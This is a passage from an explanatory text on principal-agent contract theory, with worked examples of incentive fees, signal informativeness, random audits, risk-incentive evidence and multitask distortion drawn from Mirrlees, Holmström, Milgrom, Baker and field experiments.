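A normal distribution has no such cut-off, because every outcome is possible under either level of effort. Mirrlees found that the client can still come as close as she likes to the first best. Suppose the shop's earnings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 120 and a mean of 240 with fieldwork and 120 without. As before, fieldwork lowers the analyst's utility by 2 units. The client pays him a flat fee unless earnings fall below some threshold, when she imposes a penalty just large enough to make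 him do the fieldwork.

| Threshold | Chance of penalty if he works | Chance of penalty if he slacks | Penalty needed, in utility | Average loss to an analyst who works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15 | 0.33 |
| −120 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 93 | 0.13 |
| −240 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 1,517 | 0.05 |

As the threshold falls, the penalty becomes enormous but so rare that the analyst needs less and less compensation for the threat of it. This happens because very bad outcomes are strong evidence that he slacked. Earnings below −240 are about 43 times as likely if he slacks as if he works, and the ratio increases without limit as the threshold falls further.

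No contract is best, because the client can always improve on it by choosing a lower threshold and a harsher penalty. The general condition fails for the same reason. Far enough down the curve, the evidence term makes the right-hand side negative, so it cannot equal the left-hand side, which is a ratio of two positive numbers.

The scheme requires penalties of unlimited size. The square-root analyst can't lose more utility than his fee gives him, which here is a little over 12 units, so even the penalty of 15 in the first row is impossible for him. Holmström's 1979 paper sets a minimum and a maximum fee, because the agent's and the principal's wealth limit what each can pay. Under some technical assumptions, a best contract then exists. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that modern legal contracts don't look much like Mirrlees's scheme, and that later work concentrated on settings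 where it would be infeasible. These restrictions solve the mathematical problem but leave a doubt about the model, because with ordinary bell-shaped noise and no limits on pay, the model implies a scheme that nobody uses.

### Why real contracts are simpler

The same doubt applies to less extreme cases. The best pay schedule depends on the exact probability of every outcome under every action, so it can curve, jump or even fall as the outcome improves, and a slight change in the probabilities can change its shape. Yet many real agents are paid a simple commission, piece rate or share of the profit.

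In 1979 Holmström thought that the complexity of real contracts supported the theory, citing insurance policies and the clauses that firms write for strikes, accidents and natural disasters. He is more critical in his Nobel lecture. Piece rates appear in many kinds of work, and he doesn't believe that all those jobs happen to have similar likelihood ratios. In his slides for the lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018), he calls the optimal contract "oversensitive to information" and the model of limited use for predicting a contract's shape. The two positions are compatible because a contract can list many contingencies and still pay a plain percentage in each, although the general condition gives no reason to expect a percentage.

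How much the principal loses by using a simple contract depends on the actions available to the agent. Dütting and colleagues compare the best contract with the best linear one, which pays a fixed share of the outcome and no salary, for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. In their main example there are three actions, which cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7. The best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise, and it leaves the principal 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best linear contract. With n actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear one, but a large gap requires many actions and a wide spread in both their costs and their average rewards.

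#### An agent who can adjust as he goes

Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a different answer in 1987. They argued that the basic model is lopsided because the principal can fine-tune the fee for every possible outcome, while the agent chooses his effort only once. A real salesman can see how the month is going and respond. If he has already reached the target for a bonus, or can no longer reach it, he can hold new orders back until next month. Under a plain commission, one more sale earns him the same amount on any day of the month.

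In their model the agent works through many short periods. In each period he chooses his effort knowing everything that has happened so far, and then either makes a sale or doesn't. His utility is exponential, so his attitude to risk doesn't change as his earnings build up, and the cost of his effort is a sum of money. Every period therefore poses the same problem, and the best contract pays the same bonus for every sale. Total pay is linear in total sales, regardless of when in the month the sales occurred. When the periods become very short, total output has a normal distribution whose average depends on effort, as in Mirrlees's case, but here an optimal contract exists and is linear.

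The formula for the agent's share follows in a few steps. Let output be x = e + ε, where ε is noise with average 0 and variance σ². The fee is βx + k, where β is the agent's share and k a fixed payment. Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so a larger c means that the cost of further effort rises faster. Let r be his *risk aversion*, which is 1 divided by his risk tolerance. For him the contract is worth as much as a certain

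βe + k − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2,

where the last term is his risk premium. He chooses the effort that maximises this, e = β/c. The fixed payment only moves money between the parties, so the best share is the one that maximises their joint gain, e − ce²/2 − rβ²σ²/2. Substituting e = β/c and setting the derivative to zero gives

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

The share is 1 if the agent is risk neutral or there is no noise. It falls as he becomes more risk averse, as output becomes noisier, and as his effort becomes less responsive to pay.

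Suppose risk tolerance is 100, so that r = 0.01, with c = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 100. Then rcσ² = 1 and the agent should get half of the output. The joint gain is 25, compared with 50 if the principal could see the agent's effort. If the agent got the whole output, he would work twice as hard, but the risk premium would cancel the entire gain, leaving the parties no better off than with a flat fee. If the standard deviation doubled to 200, his optimal share would fall to one fifth.

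This is probably the most widely used formula in the theory, and researchers often apply it without checking its assumptions. The proof assumes that the agent acts repeatedly and can watch his own progress. The analyst in the worked example chooses one site and then waits a year, so the proof doesn't cover him. His two possible fees, 169 and 64, fit a linear formula of 64 plus 35 per cent of what the shop earns, but only because any two points lie on a straight line.

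#### A principal who doesn't know what the agent could do

In his 2015 answer, Gabriel Carroll drops the premise that the principal knows every action open to the agent. She knows some of them and suspects there are others. She judges each contract by its guarantee, which is her average gain in the worst case over the other actions the agent might have. Both parties are risk neutral and the agent has limited liability. Dütting and colleagues state that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one.

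An example shows why a fixed share does well. Suppose the client knows one way to run a project, which costs the agent 25 and earns 200 or nothing with equal chances. The agent can also refuse and get nothing. If the client were sure that he had no other way to run it, she would pay him 50 for earning 200. On average, that covers his cost and leaves her 75. But it also leaves him with no net gain, so he would prefer any free shortcut that had even a tiny chance of earning 200, and the profit she can be sure of is therefore close to zero.

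If she gives him half of the earnings instead, the known method leaves him 50 − 25 = 25 on average. He will switch to another method only if it also leaves him at least 25. The project must then earn at least 50, so her half is at least 25. Sharing the earnings ties her gain to his, whatever he does. But if he has no shortcut, she makes 50 instead of 75.

Whether the client should accept that loss depends on how seriously she takes the worst case. If she thinks shortcuts are unlikely, she could reasonably prefer the bonus. Carroll's result also leaves out risk aversion, which was the reason for limiting incentives in the worked example, so it can't be used to determine how much of the fee should be insurance. Holmström admires the paper but finds that the approach is not as tractable as his own model with Milgrom, "at least not yet".

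Other results also support linear contracts. In 1978, Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro showed that a similar worst-case argument could justify the equal split common in sharecropping. Dütting and colleagues report that linear contracts also give the best guarantee when the principal knows each action's cost and average reward but not the full distribution of outcomes. Linear contracts are also easier to find by trial and error. A principal who sets the agent's share slightly too high loses only a little, whereas a small mistake in a more elaborate schedule can lead the agent to choose a different action.

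In all of these contracts, from the fees of 169 and 64 to Carroll's fixed share, payment depends on the outcome itself, so the client and the analyst must be able to establish what the shop earned.

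## Paying on weak or noisy evidence of the outcome

The analyst wants his fee when he hands in his report, but nobody will know for a year whether the shop makes money. If the client could base the fee only on the shop's earnings, she would have to offer a flat fee and accept that he would spend two afternoons with the map. But she may be able to base it on other evidence.

A risk-neutral client's best fee schedule depends on the outcome only as evidence of effort, so other evidence can replace it. Holmström gives an example from accident insurance. Suppose a driver's care affects how likely he is to crash but not how bad the crash is. The size of the loss matters a great deal to the insurer, but it is not evidence of his care. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge him the same deductible for every accident and cover the rest. Conversely, a log of site visits earns the client nothing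 but may be an excellent basis for the analyst's fee.

### Which signals are worth using

According to the *informativeness principle*, a signal belongs in the contract if and only if it adds to what the outcome already reveals about effort. Let p(x, y | e) be the probability of outcome x and signal y together when the agent chooses effort e. The signal adds nothing if

p(x, y | e) = g(x, y) · h(x, e)

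for some functions g and h. Effort then enters only alongside x, so for any given outcome the likelihood ratio is the same whatever y turns out to be. Statisticians call x a *sufficient statistic* in this case.

Holmström's proof has two parts. If y adds nothing, a fee that varies with y is a pointless gamble for the agent, and the principal can replace it with a sure sum he likes equally well. This leaves his incentives unchanged and costs her no more. If y does add something, she can pay him slightly more when y is favourable and slightly less when it isn't. The risk premium on this gamble grows with the square of the stake, while the improvement in incentives grows in proportion to the stake, so the improvement outweighs the premium when the stake is small enough.

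So even poor evidence has some value. For the square-root analyst, one can calculate how much. Let z be the evidence term from the general condition, 1 − p_L/p_H. The best contract gives him a utility of 12 + kz, where k is just large enough to make him work, and the risk premium is

4 / E[z²],

where 4 is the square of his cost of effort and the average assumes high effort. When the client sees only the outcome, E[z²] is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2² = 1, so the premium is 4, as before. Now suppose that she also phones him once and forms an impression. It is favourable with probability 0.55 if he is working hard and 0.45 if he isn't, whatever later happens to the shop. Using this flimsy evidence as well reduces the premium to 3.70. The saving is about $300, so the call is worth making if it costs less than that.

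The principle also implies that the client should ignore some evidence. If a consultant predicts whether the shop will succeed, and the client later sees whether it did, she learns nothing more about the analyst's effort from the prediction. Basing the analyst's pay partly on the prediction would only add risk.

Holmström notes that the result can fail if the principal restricts herself to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, describe an extreme case in which pay falls sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. Better information may then increase shirking, because an agent who no longer fears an inaccurate reading can shirk right up to that level instead of leaving a margin. The principal therefore needs to adjust the fee schedule when the evidence improves.

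### Shared luck

A signal can be worth using even if the agent cannot influence it. Suppose that one year in ten, a slump ruins every new shop in town, however good its site. An established competitor loses money only in a slump, so its accounts show whether there was one. The overall chances of success are still 0.8 and 0.4.

| | Probability, high effort | Probability, low effort | Best fee |
|---|---|---|---|
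| Shop succeeds | 0.8 | 0.4 | 158 |
| Shop fails, competitor also loses money | 0.1 | 0.1 | 144 |
| Shop fails, competitor does well | 0.1 | 0.5 | 57 |

A failure in a slump is equally likely whether or not the analyst worked, so the client pays him 144, the flat fee she would pay if she could see his effort. A failure in an ordinary year is five times as likely if he slacked, so she pays him less than the 64 he would get if she couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The risk premium falls from 4 to 2.2. She couldn't measure his effort from the competitor's accounts alone, but they affect how strongly a failed shop suggests that he slacked.

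Holmström's repairman is in a similar position when the machine also contains a part he can't maintain. If that part breaks, the best contract pays him more than if a part he maintains had broken after the same running time, because the owner learns that the parts he maintains were still working. This is better evidence of care the longer the machine had run.

Researchers have used the informativeness principle to criticize chief executives' pay, asking why boards leave out signals that would separate performance from luck. One response is to base pay on how a firm does relative to its peers, but this can change executives' decisions. Wruck and Wu, in *Relative Versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making*, find that after firms switch to relative pay, their share prices move less closely with the industry and their firm-specific risk rises. In the slump example, the competitor's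 accounts are a clean signal only because the analyst can't choose how much his shop resembles its competitor.

### Evidence against the wrong kind of shirking

Holmström's proof relies on the first-order approach, which considers only whether the agent would work slightly less. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, study cases where the agent is more tempted to do something else. They describe a manager who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or put the firm's money into a far-fetched project that interests him personally. A record of his office hours would help to detect shirking. But if he is tempted by the pet project instead, the record is useless because he will be at his desk either way. An audit of where the money went would help to detect both.

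Chaigneau and colleagues call a signal *globally informative* if it helps to distinguish the action that the principal wants from every alternative. Such a signal can still have no value. Suppose the analyst has two equally tempting shortcuts, skipping the pedestrian counts and skipping the leases. If he does all the work, a success is equally likely to come from a busy street or a cheap lease. If he skips the counts, it is twice as likely to come from a cheap lease, and if he skips the leases, it is twice as likely to come from a busy street. Paying more for busy-street successes would discourage him from skipping the counts but encourage him just as much to skip the leases, so the client does best to pay the same for both kinds of success.

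This stalemate requires the shortcuts to be exactly equally tempting. If one is slightly more tempting, the client gains by adjusting the fee to discourage it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that the parameters that produce such ties have measure zero, so a globally informative signal almost always has value when the principal has to give up the first best to get the effort she wants. In practice, however, she has to know which alternatives are open to the agent to decide which evidence to collect.

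Chaigneau and colleagues note another exception, which is that an informative signal may have no value when limited liability puts a floor on pay. For instance, if a risk-neutral analyst already receives nothing after a failure, the client can't use evidence that one failure was more blameworthy than another.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Return to the client who must pay before she knows how the shop will do. She can hire a consultant to inspect the site and predict success or failure. The prediction is right with probability q, whichever way the shop turns out, and the analyst can influence it only by choosing a better site. If he works hard, the site passes with probability

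P = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

If he doesn't, it passes with probability 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q. Fieldwork therefore raises the chance of a pass by 0.4(2q − 1). It still costs him 2 units of utility, so a pass has to be worth 5/(2q − 1) units more to him than a fail. His average utility from the fee must still be 12, and his average pay is

144 + P(1 − P) × [5/(2q − 1)]².

At 75 per cent accuracy, P is 0.65 and the gap is 10. He needs a utility of 15.5 after a pass and 5.5 after a fail, so the fees are 240.25 and 30.25. The average fee is 144 + 0.2275 × 100 = 166.75, compared with 148 when the client could see the outcome.

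| Accuracy | Gap in utility | Fee after pass | Fee after fail | Average fee | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 169 | 64 | 148 | 92 |
| 90% | 6.25 | 186 | 54 | 151.5 | 88.5 |
| 75% | 10 | 240 | 30 | 166.75 | 73.25 |
| 65% | 16.7 | 355 | 5 | 211 | 29 |
| 60% | 25 | 625 | 0 | 350 | −110 |

A fairly good test costs the client little, but the risk premium climbs quickly as accuracy falls. It is 4 for a perfect test, 22.75 at 75 per cent accuracy and 67 at 65 per cent. She can instead pay a flat 100 for low effort, which gains her 20. High effort is worth 120 more to her than low effort, so she will pay at most 220 for it on average. The average fee reaches 220 when accuracy falls to about 64 per cent, and below that she does better with the flat fee.

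At 60 per cent, an average utility of 12 and a gap of 25 would require a utility of −2 after a fail, but pay cannot fall below zero. To keep the gap at 25, the client has to pay nothing after a fail and 625 after a pass. The analyst's expected utility after the cost of effort is 0.56 × 25 − 2 = 12. This is 2 more than he needs to take the job, so he now earns a rent, and she also pays for the risk he bears. She would offer this contract only if a successful shop were worth more than 625.

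If a test is right 50 per cent of the time, a worker is equally likely to pass however hard he works, so no payment schedule can motivate him. A test that is right 25 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 75 per cent of the time, because the client can reverse its results.

Noise is also expensive if the analyst is risk neutral but has no money and no other job. Suppose again that fieldwork costs him 44 in money. With a test that is right 75 per cent of the time, the client must pay him 220 after a pass to make fieldwork worthwhile. He then receives 143 on average, including a rent of 99. If the client could see the outcome, the rent would be 44. She would keep 97 on average with the test, but 120 if she paid nothing and accepted low effort. If he could afford to pay her in advance, the noise would cost her nothing, since she could charge him the amount of the rent up front.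 Harris and Raviv proved more generally that monitoring has no value when the agent is risk neutral and the fee can transfer all the risk to him.

A second consultant who was also right 75 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce the original, risk-averse analyst's average fee from 166.75 to 156. The best contract would pay the analyst 213 if both consultants passed the work, 21 if both failed it and the riskless 144 if they disagreed. The client should hire the second consultant if he charges less than about 10.7.

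*Optimal monitoring design* (2020) considers a principal who can keep buying independent signals at a constant price, deciding after each one whether to buy another. Her best plan is to stop once the accumulated evidence crosses an upper or a lower threshold, and to pay one of two wages depending on which it crosses. This may help explain why so many contracts have a single bonus.

### When to look more closely

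Often the principal sees the outcome for free and can pay to investigate further. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) shows that in a variety of settings she should investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level.

The worked example shows why it is better to audit failures than successes. Suppose an audit reveals exactly how hard the analyst worked. The client can promise him 144 unless an audit shows that he slacked. If she audits every failure, cutting his fee to 75 when an audit shows slacking is enough to make him work. He bears no risk if he works hard, so she saves the whole premium of 4. Only a fifth of shops fail when he works hard, so auditing failures is worthwhile if an audit costs less than 20. Auditing every success would also make him work, but it would detect slacking less often. She would also pay for four times as many audits, so it would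 be worthwhile only if an audit cost less than 5.

Dye allowed for random audits and found that a fixed rule was better in the settings he studied. In this example, though, random audits can save the client money. If she pays nothing when an audit shows slacking, she needs to audit only 28 per cent of failures, or about one shop in eighteen. Holmström observed that random checks are especially effective when the signal is very precise. If the check reveals the action itself and the principal can impose large enough penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough. This resembles Mirrlees's scheme of severe penalties for very bad outcomes, but here the principal chooses how rare the penalty is.

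Random checks can work with rewards too. Suppose that finding out whether the shop succeeded costs 36. The client could always check, and pay 169 for a success and 64 for a failure. Or she could check one time in three, pay 225 for a success and nothing for a failure, and pay 144 when she doesn't check. This raises the average fee from 148 to 156 but lowers the average cost of checking from 36 to 12, so the total falls from 184 to 168. Checking even less often would increase the risk premium by more than it saved on checks.

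A risk-neutral analyst requires no risk premium, so the principal can check less often and promise a larger reward. Suppose he has no money and no other job, and she must pay him 110 after a success if she always checks. If she checks only one time in a hundred, she can promise him 11,000 for a verified success. This keeps his average pay at 88 and cuts the average cost of checking by 99%.

In practice, she would be promising $11 million for a shop worth $300,000, and she may not have that much money. She would also be tempted to break the promise, because once the analyst has done the work, checking can only cost her money. Nobody can easily prove that she drew lots honestly, so she could say that his shop had not come up. The threat of an audit has a similar weakness. If the contract works, she knows that he worked hard and that the audit will clear him, so she is tempted to save the expense.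 An analyst who expects her to break the promise or skip the audit will do no fieldwork.

She can make the promise more credible by having an outsider run the draw and the checks, or by employing many analysts and caring about her reputation with them. Both remedies work better for moderate stakes, because a very large payment gives the parties more reason to bribe the outsider and makes any mistake more costly.

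People may respond to a small chance of payment more strongly than the standard model implies. *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2021) reports an experiment in which contracts that paid with a small probability produced better performance than traditional ones. This result supports using rare payments to motivate agents, but the principal still has to be willing to make those payments when they come due.

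When the work continues over time, the principal must also decide whether to announce inspections in advance. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2023) studies a regulator who inspects a firm whose quality changes gradually and depends partly on hidden effort. Predictable reviews tend to be best when moral hazard is weak. If the regulator uses the information only to motivate the firm, purely random inspections are best.

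### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

In the share formula, β = 1/(1 + rcσ²), noisier evidence means weaker incentives. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies that looked for this pattern.

| | Weaker incentives where risk is higher | Stronger incentives where risk is higher | No significant relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
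| Sharecroppers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Franchising | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The executive studies mostly compared pay incentives, such as the fraction of the firm that an executive owned, with the volatility of the firm's returns. The sharecropping studies compared the farmer's share of the crop with the variability of yields or profits. The franchising studies tested whether firms in riskier settings were more likely to franchise an outlet, which gave the operator strong incentives, instead of running it with a salaried manager. Seven studies of other occupations showed no systematic pattern.

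Prendergast's explanation is that risk also affects how much the principal delegates. He describes a construction company that pays its project manager in Canada mostly a salary but ties the pay of its manager in Armenia to the project's profits. Head office knows how to do business in Canada, so it can issue instructions and check that the manager follows them. It doesn't know what the manager in Armenia should do, so it lets him decide and pays him for results.

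His model applies to the client's choice of site. Suppose two sites look equally good to her, but their returns vary independently with standard deviation σ, and the analyst can tell which is better. Letting the analyst choose raises her expected return by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If she pays him for his hours, he will choose the site he personally prefers, so she must pay on results to benefit from his knowledge. If measuring results costs 20 more than watching his hours, and his personal preference is slight, she should delegate when σ exceeds about 35. Pay based on output therefore appears in the riskier case, even though the agent in the model is indifferent to risk.

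Prendergast doesn't claim that the cost of risk is unimportant. The prediction can also reverse if results are easier to falsify in uncertain places. If Armenian accounts were easy to doctor, for example, the company might avoid basing pay on them. He therefore expects the positive relationship mainly where good measures of output exist, as in farming and franchising.

There are at least two other explanations. In *Managerial Incentive Problems and Return Distributions*, Szalay and Yokeeswaran (2014) model managers who choose how volatile their firms' profits are. If managers who tolerate risk well also mind effort less, they will tend to have both strong incentives and volatile firms, even though the volatility didn't cause the incentives. Prendergast's *Uncertainty and incentives* (2002) instead emphasizes subjective appraisal. Supervisors' feelings about a subordinate sometimes affect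 their ratings, which could hide the relationship the theory predicts.

The studies may also be measuring the wrong kind of risk. The σ² in the formula is noise in the evidence about effort. Profits are volatile in a town with frequent slumps, but if a competitor's accounts show each slump, the client can remove most of that volatility from the analyst's fee. Strong incentives can therefore make sense even in a volatile business.

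Studies that examine a change in risk within the same job avoid some of these problems, and their results fit the theory better. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking* examines firms that had exposed workers to chemicals later found to be carcinogenic. The discovery unexpectedly raised the firms' legal and regulatory risk, and their boards responded by reducing managers' exposure to the firms' risk. Prendergast also cites a study of sharecropping by Ackerberg and Botticini, who accounted for how farmers and landlords matched. They found that wealthier farmers, who can bear risk more easily, were more likely to rent their land and keep the whole crop.

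Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, varied the noise in the link between effort and output in a simulated workplace. When there was more noise, the participants acting as principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. But the agents produced substantially more despite the weaker incentives, and the principals earned more too. Corgnet and Hernán-González show that loss aversion could explain this. Someone who particularly dislikes falling short of the income he expects may work harder to protect himself against bad luck.

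## Paying on a measure that misses part of the outcome

The client's second consultant was useful because his mistakes were independent of the first one's. But suppose both consultants judge a site by counting the people who walk past it, and neither reads the lease. She can learn a good deal from their reports about how carefully the analyst looked for a busy street, but nothing about whether he noticed that the rent doubles after two years. Hiring more consultants who use the same method would give her a more precise count of passers-by, but still no information about the lease.

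A measure is *noisy* if it is wrong at random, which makes the principal pay too much or too little for work she wants. It is *distorted* if paying on it rewards a different mix of actions from the one she wants.

Steven Kerr described this problem in 1975, before there was a theory of it, in an article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) points out that the classic agency model can't express the problem in Kerr's title, because it treats output as a single number that covers everything the principal cares about. Gibbons gives the example of Heinz, where division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm.

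### How much a distorted measure can achieve

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the first best, even if the agent is risk neutral. Gibbons gives a version with two kinds of work. Let a₁ be the effort the analyst puts into counting passers-by and a₂ the effort he puts into leases. His work is worth f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the client, and the measure she can pay on is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The fee is a fixed sum plus b times the measure, and the work costs the analyst (a₁² + a₂²)/2.

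He does each kind of work until a little more would cost him as much as it earns him, so a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The client can make him work harder by raising b, but g fixes the proportions. The parties' joint gain is

b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2,

where f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ and |g|² for g₁² + g₂². The bonus rate that maximises it is

b = f·g/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

Here θ is the angle between the vectors f and g. Substituting this b into the joint gain gives |f|²cos²θ/2. If the client could pay for each kind of work directly, the analyst would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, and the gain would be |f|²/2. The best contract on the measure therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of that gain.

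Suppose counting and lease work are equally valuable, so f = (1,1).

| What raises the measure | g | Best bonus rate | Counting, lease work | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work equally | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 100% |
| Counting twice as much as lease work | (2, 1) | 0.6 | 1.2, 0.6 | 90% |
| Counting only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 50% |
| Counting raises it, lease work lowers it | (1, −1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0% |

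A somewhat lopsided measure does little harm. If only counting raises the measure, the analyst does the right amount of counting and no lease work. This produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, when a value of 2 at a cost of 1 was possible. The last row could arise if reading leases leads him to rule out the busiest streets. A positive bonus would then push him towards counting and away from reading leases equally, so the client does best to pay no bonus.

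A measure can also include work that has no value. Suppose only counting is valuable, but the analyst can raise his score equally well by padding the report, so f = (1,0) and g = (1,1). At a bonus rate of 1, he would do the right amount of counting and an equal amount of padding, and the cost of his effort would cancel the whole gain. The best rate is one half, which again yields half of the attainable gain. The analogous problem in machine learning is called reward hacking.

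#### What more observations can cure

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use the same angle in a model with a risk-averse agent and a noisy measure. For a single period their best bonus rate is

b = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²),

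with r for risk aversion and σ² for noise, as before. If the client averages n independent readings, σ² falls to σ²/n. The angle stays where it was. With f = (1,1) and rσ² = 1 for a single reading, the shares of the attainable gain are as follows.

| Readings averaged | Measure covers both kinds of work | Measure covers counting only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 25% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 49.5% |
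| No limit | 100% | 50% |

One reading of the complete measure is worth more here than any number of readings of the partial one.

Gibbons, drawing on Baker's later analysis, warns against choosing a measure by how closely it tracks the outcome. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager whose bonus depends on earnings still has a reason to neglect anything that pays off later. Similarly, footfall might predict shop profits very well from year to year because both rise in a boom, but the analyst, if paid on footfall, would still have no reason to read a lease.

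### When paid work crowds out unpaid work

So far the analyst's lease work has been equally hard for him however much counting he did. Usually the two tasks would compete for his time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built their model around this competition and used it to explain why so many contracts contain no bonus.

One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. Late completion can be a great nuisance to the homeowner and is easy to prove, but remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner also wants care over details and helpful advice, which no court could measure. The model assumes that an hour of attention is equally tiring for the contractor whichever part of the job he spends it on, and that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part.

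Under these assumptions the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed better paid than an hour spent on care, so he spends all his time on speed. A penalty for speed would make him spend it all on care. With a fixed wage he is indifferent between the two, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks.

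Suppose the analyst has this kind of job and is happy to work four weeks for a flat fee. Working a total of t weeks, where t is more than four, costs him the equivalent of 5(t − 4)² thousand dollars. The client gains 40√(t₁t₂) thousand dollars from t₁ weeks of counting and t₂ weeks on leases. For a flat fee he will spend two weeks on each task, which is worth 80 to her. If she could measure both tasks, she would have him spend three weeks on each, for a value of 120 and a net gain of 100 after subtracting his cost. If she can measure only the counting and pays a bonus for it, he will count for more than four weeks and spend no time on leases, so she gains nothing from his work. The flat fee is better because it loses only a fifth of the attainable net gain.

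In less extreme cases the bonus is weak but not zero. Leaving noise aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the bonus on the measured task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is the rate at which more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which more of the unmeasured task raises its own marginal cost. The agent drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an hour of counting is worth $100, an hour on leases is worth $80, and each extra hour of counting takes half an hour away from leases. The bonus should then be $60 an hour. If each extra hour of counting instead led to an extra half-hour on leases, the bonus should be $140 an hour.

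Poor measurement of one task can therefore weaken the incentive on another that the principal measures perfectly. Holmström describes a salesman who produces sales, which his employer can count, and a reputation for the firm, which she can judge only from erratic customer feedback. If he can move his time freely between the two and she needs both, the commission on sales has to match the reward for reputation, or he will drop whichever pays less. The noise in the feedback then limits both rates. With the numbers used earlier for the share formula, the salesman would keep the whole value of his sales if only sales mattered and she could measure them perfectly. If she needs sales and reputation in equal amounts, and measures reputation with an error whose standard deviation is 100, both rates fall to one half.

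#### The premise about unpaid effort

All of this depends on the agent doing some useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that whether he would do so makes no difference in models with a single task, because the bonus raises his effort above that level anyway. It matters a great deal when there are several tasks, because a bonus for one can displace effort he would otherwise have put into the others.

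If the analyst disliked even the first hour of work, a flat fee would get the client no counting and no lease work. In the example with 40√(t₁t₂), no contract on counting alone would then be worth signing. But if counting had some value by itself, the client should pay for it at the full rate, as she did when the measure covered only counting and the best bonus rate was 1. She would lose no lease work by doing so, because he would not have read the leases anyway.

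The argument for flat pay therefore depends on evidence that people in the job do it decently on a salary. It also assumes that they have no preference between tasks. An analyst who slightly preferred fieldwork to paperwork would shift effort towards the counting even on a flat fee, and the client could not prove it.

### Evidence from schools and factories

Many scandals show that people will manipulate a measure under pressure. Managers at Wells Fargo, under daily sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Holmström reports that the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties, as well as damaging its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. Such cases can't be used to estimate how much useful work a bonus ordinarily displaces, because that requires a comparison with similar people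 who had no bonus.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, made such a comparison in rural Kenya, where a charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes depended on pupils' results in district exams. Pupils at the prize schools did better on those exams but not on others. Their teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. This is good evidence of distortion but weaker evidence of displacement, because results on the other exams didn't fall.

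A factory experiment gives better evidence of displacement. Hong, Hossain, List and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, gave 126 workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and tracked the quality of what they made. Workers whose base pay was a flat wage produced much more, and quality dropped sharply. Among workers already on piece rates, output rose only a little and quality did not change. This difference fits the premise about unpaid effort, since the workers on flat wages had presumably been taking more care before the bonus and so could cut back more.

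Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found no such harm. They randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh to individual bonuses, group bonuses or none, and based the bonuses on pupils' improvement in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which did not count toward teachers' bonuses.

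India's results differed from Kenya's because the Indian tests included questions that pupils could not answer by rote, so coaching for them was closer to teaching. A child who reads better will also do better in social studies. The angle between f and g in the formula was therefore probably small in India. Both results are consistent with the theory, so a school board can't tell from the theory alone whether a proposed bonus will help, and someone also has to find out what raises the score.

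Prendergast (1999) expected employers to avoid explicit performance pay in jobs where workers have many opportunities to shift effort, and to use it in simpler jobs. The usual example of a simple job comes from Edward Lazear's study of a firm that installs car windscreens, which Gibbons cites. Output rose when the firm moved from salaries to piece rates, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted faster workers.

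### Remedies and their limits

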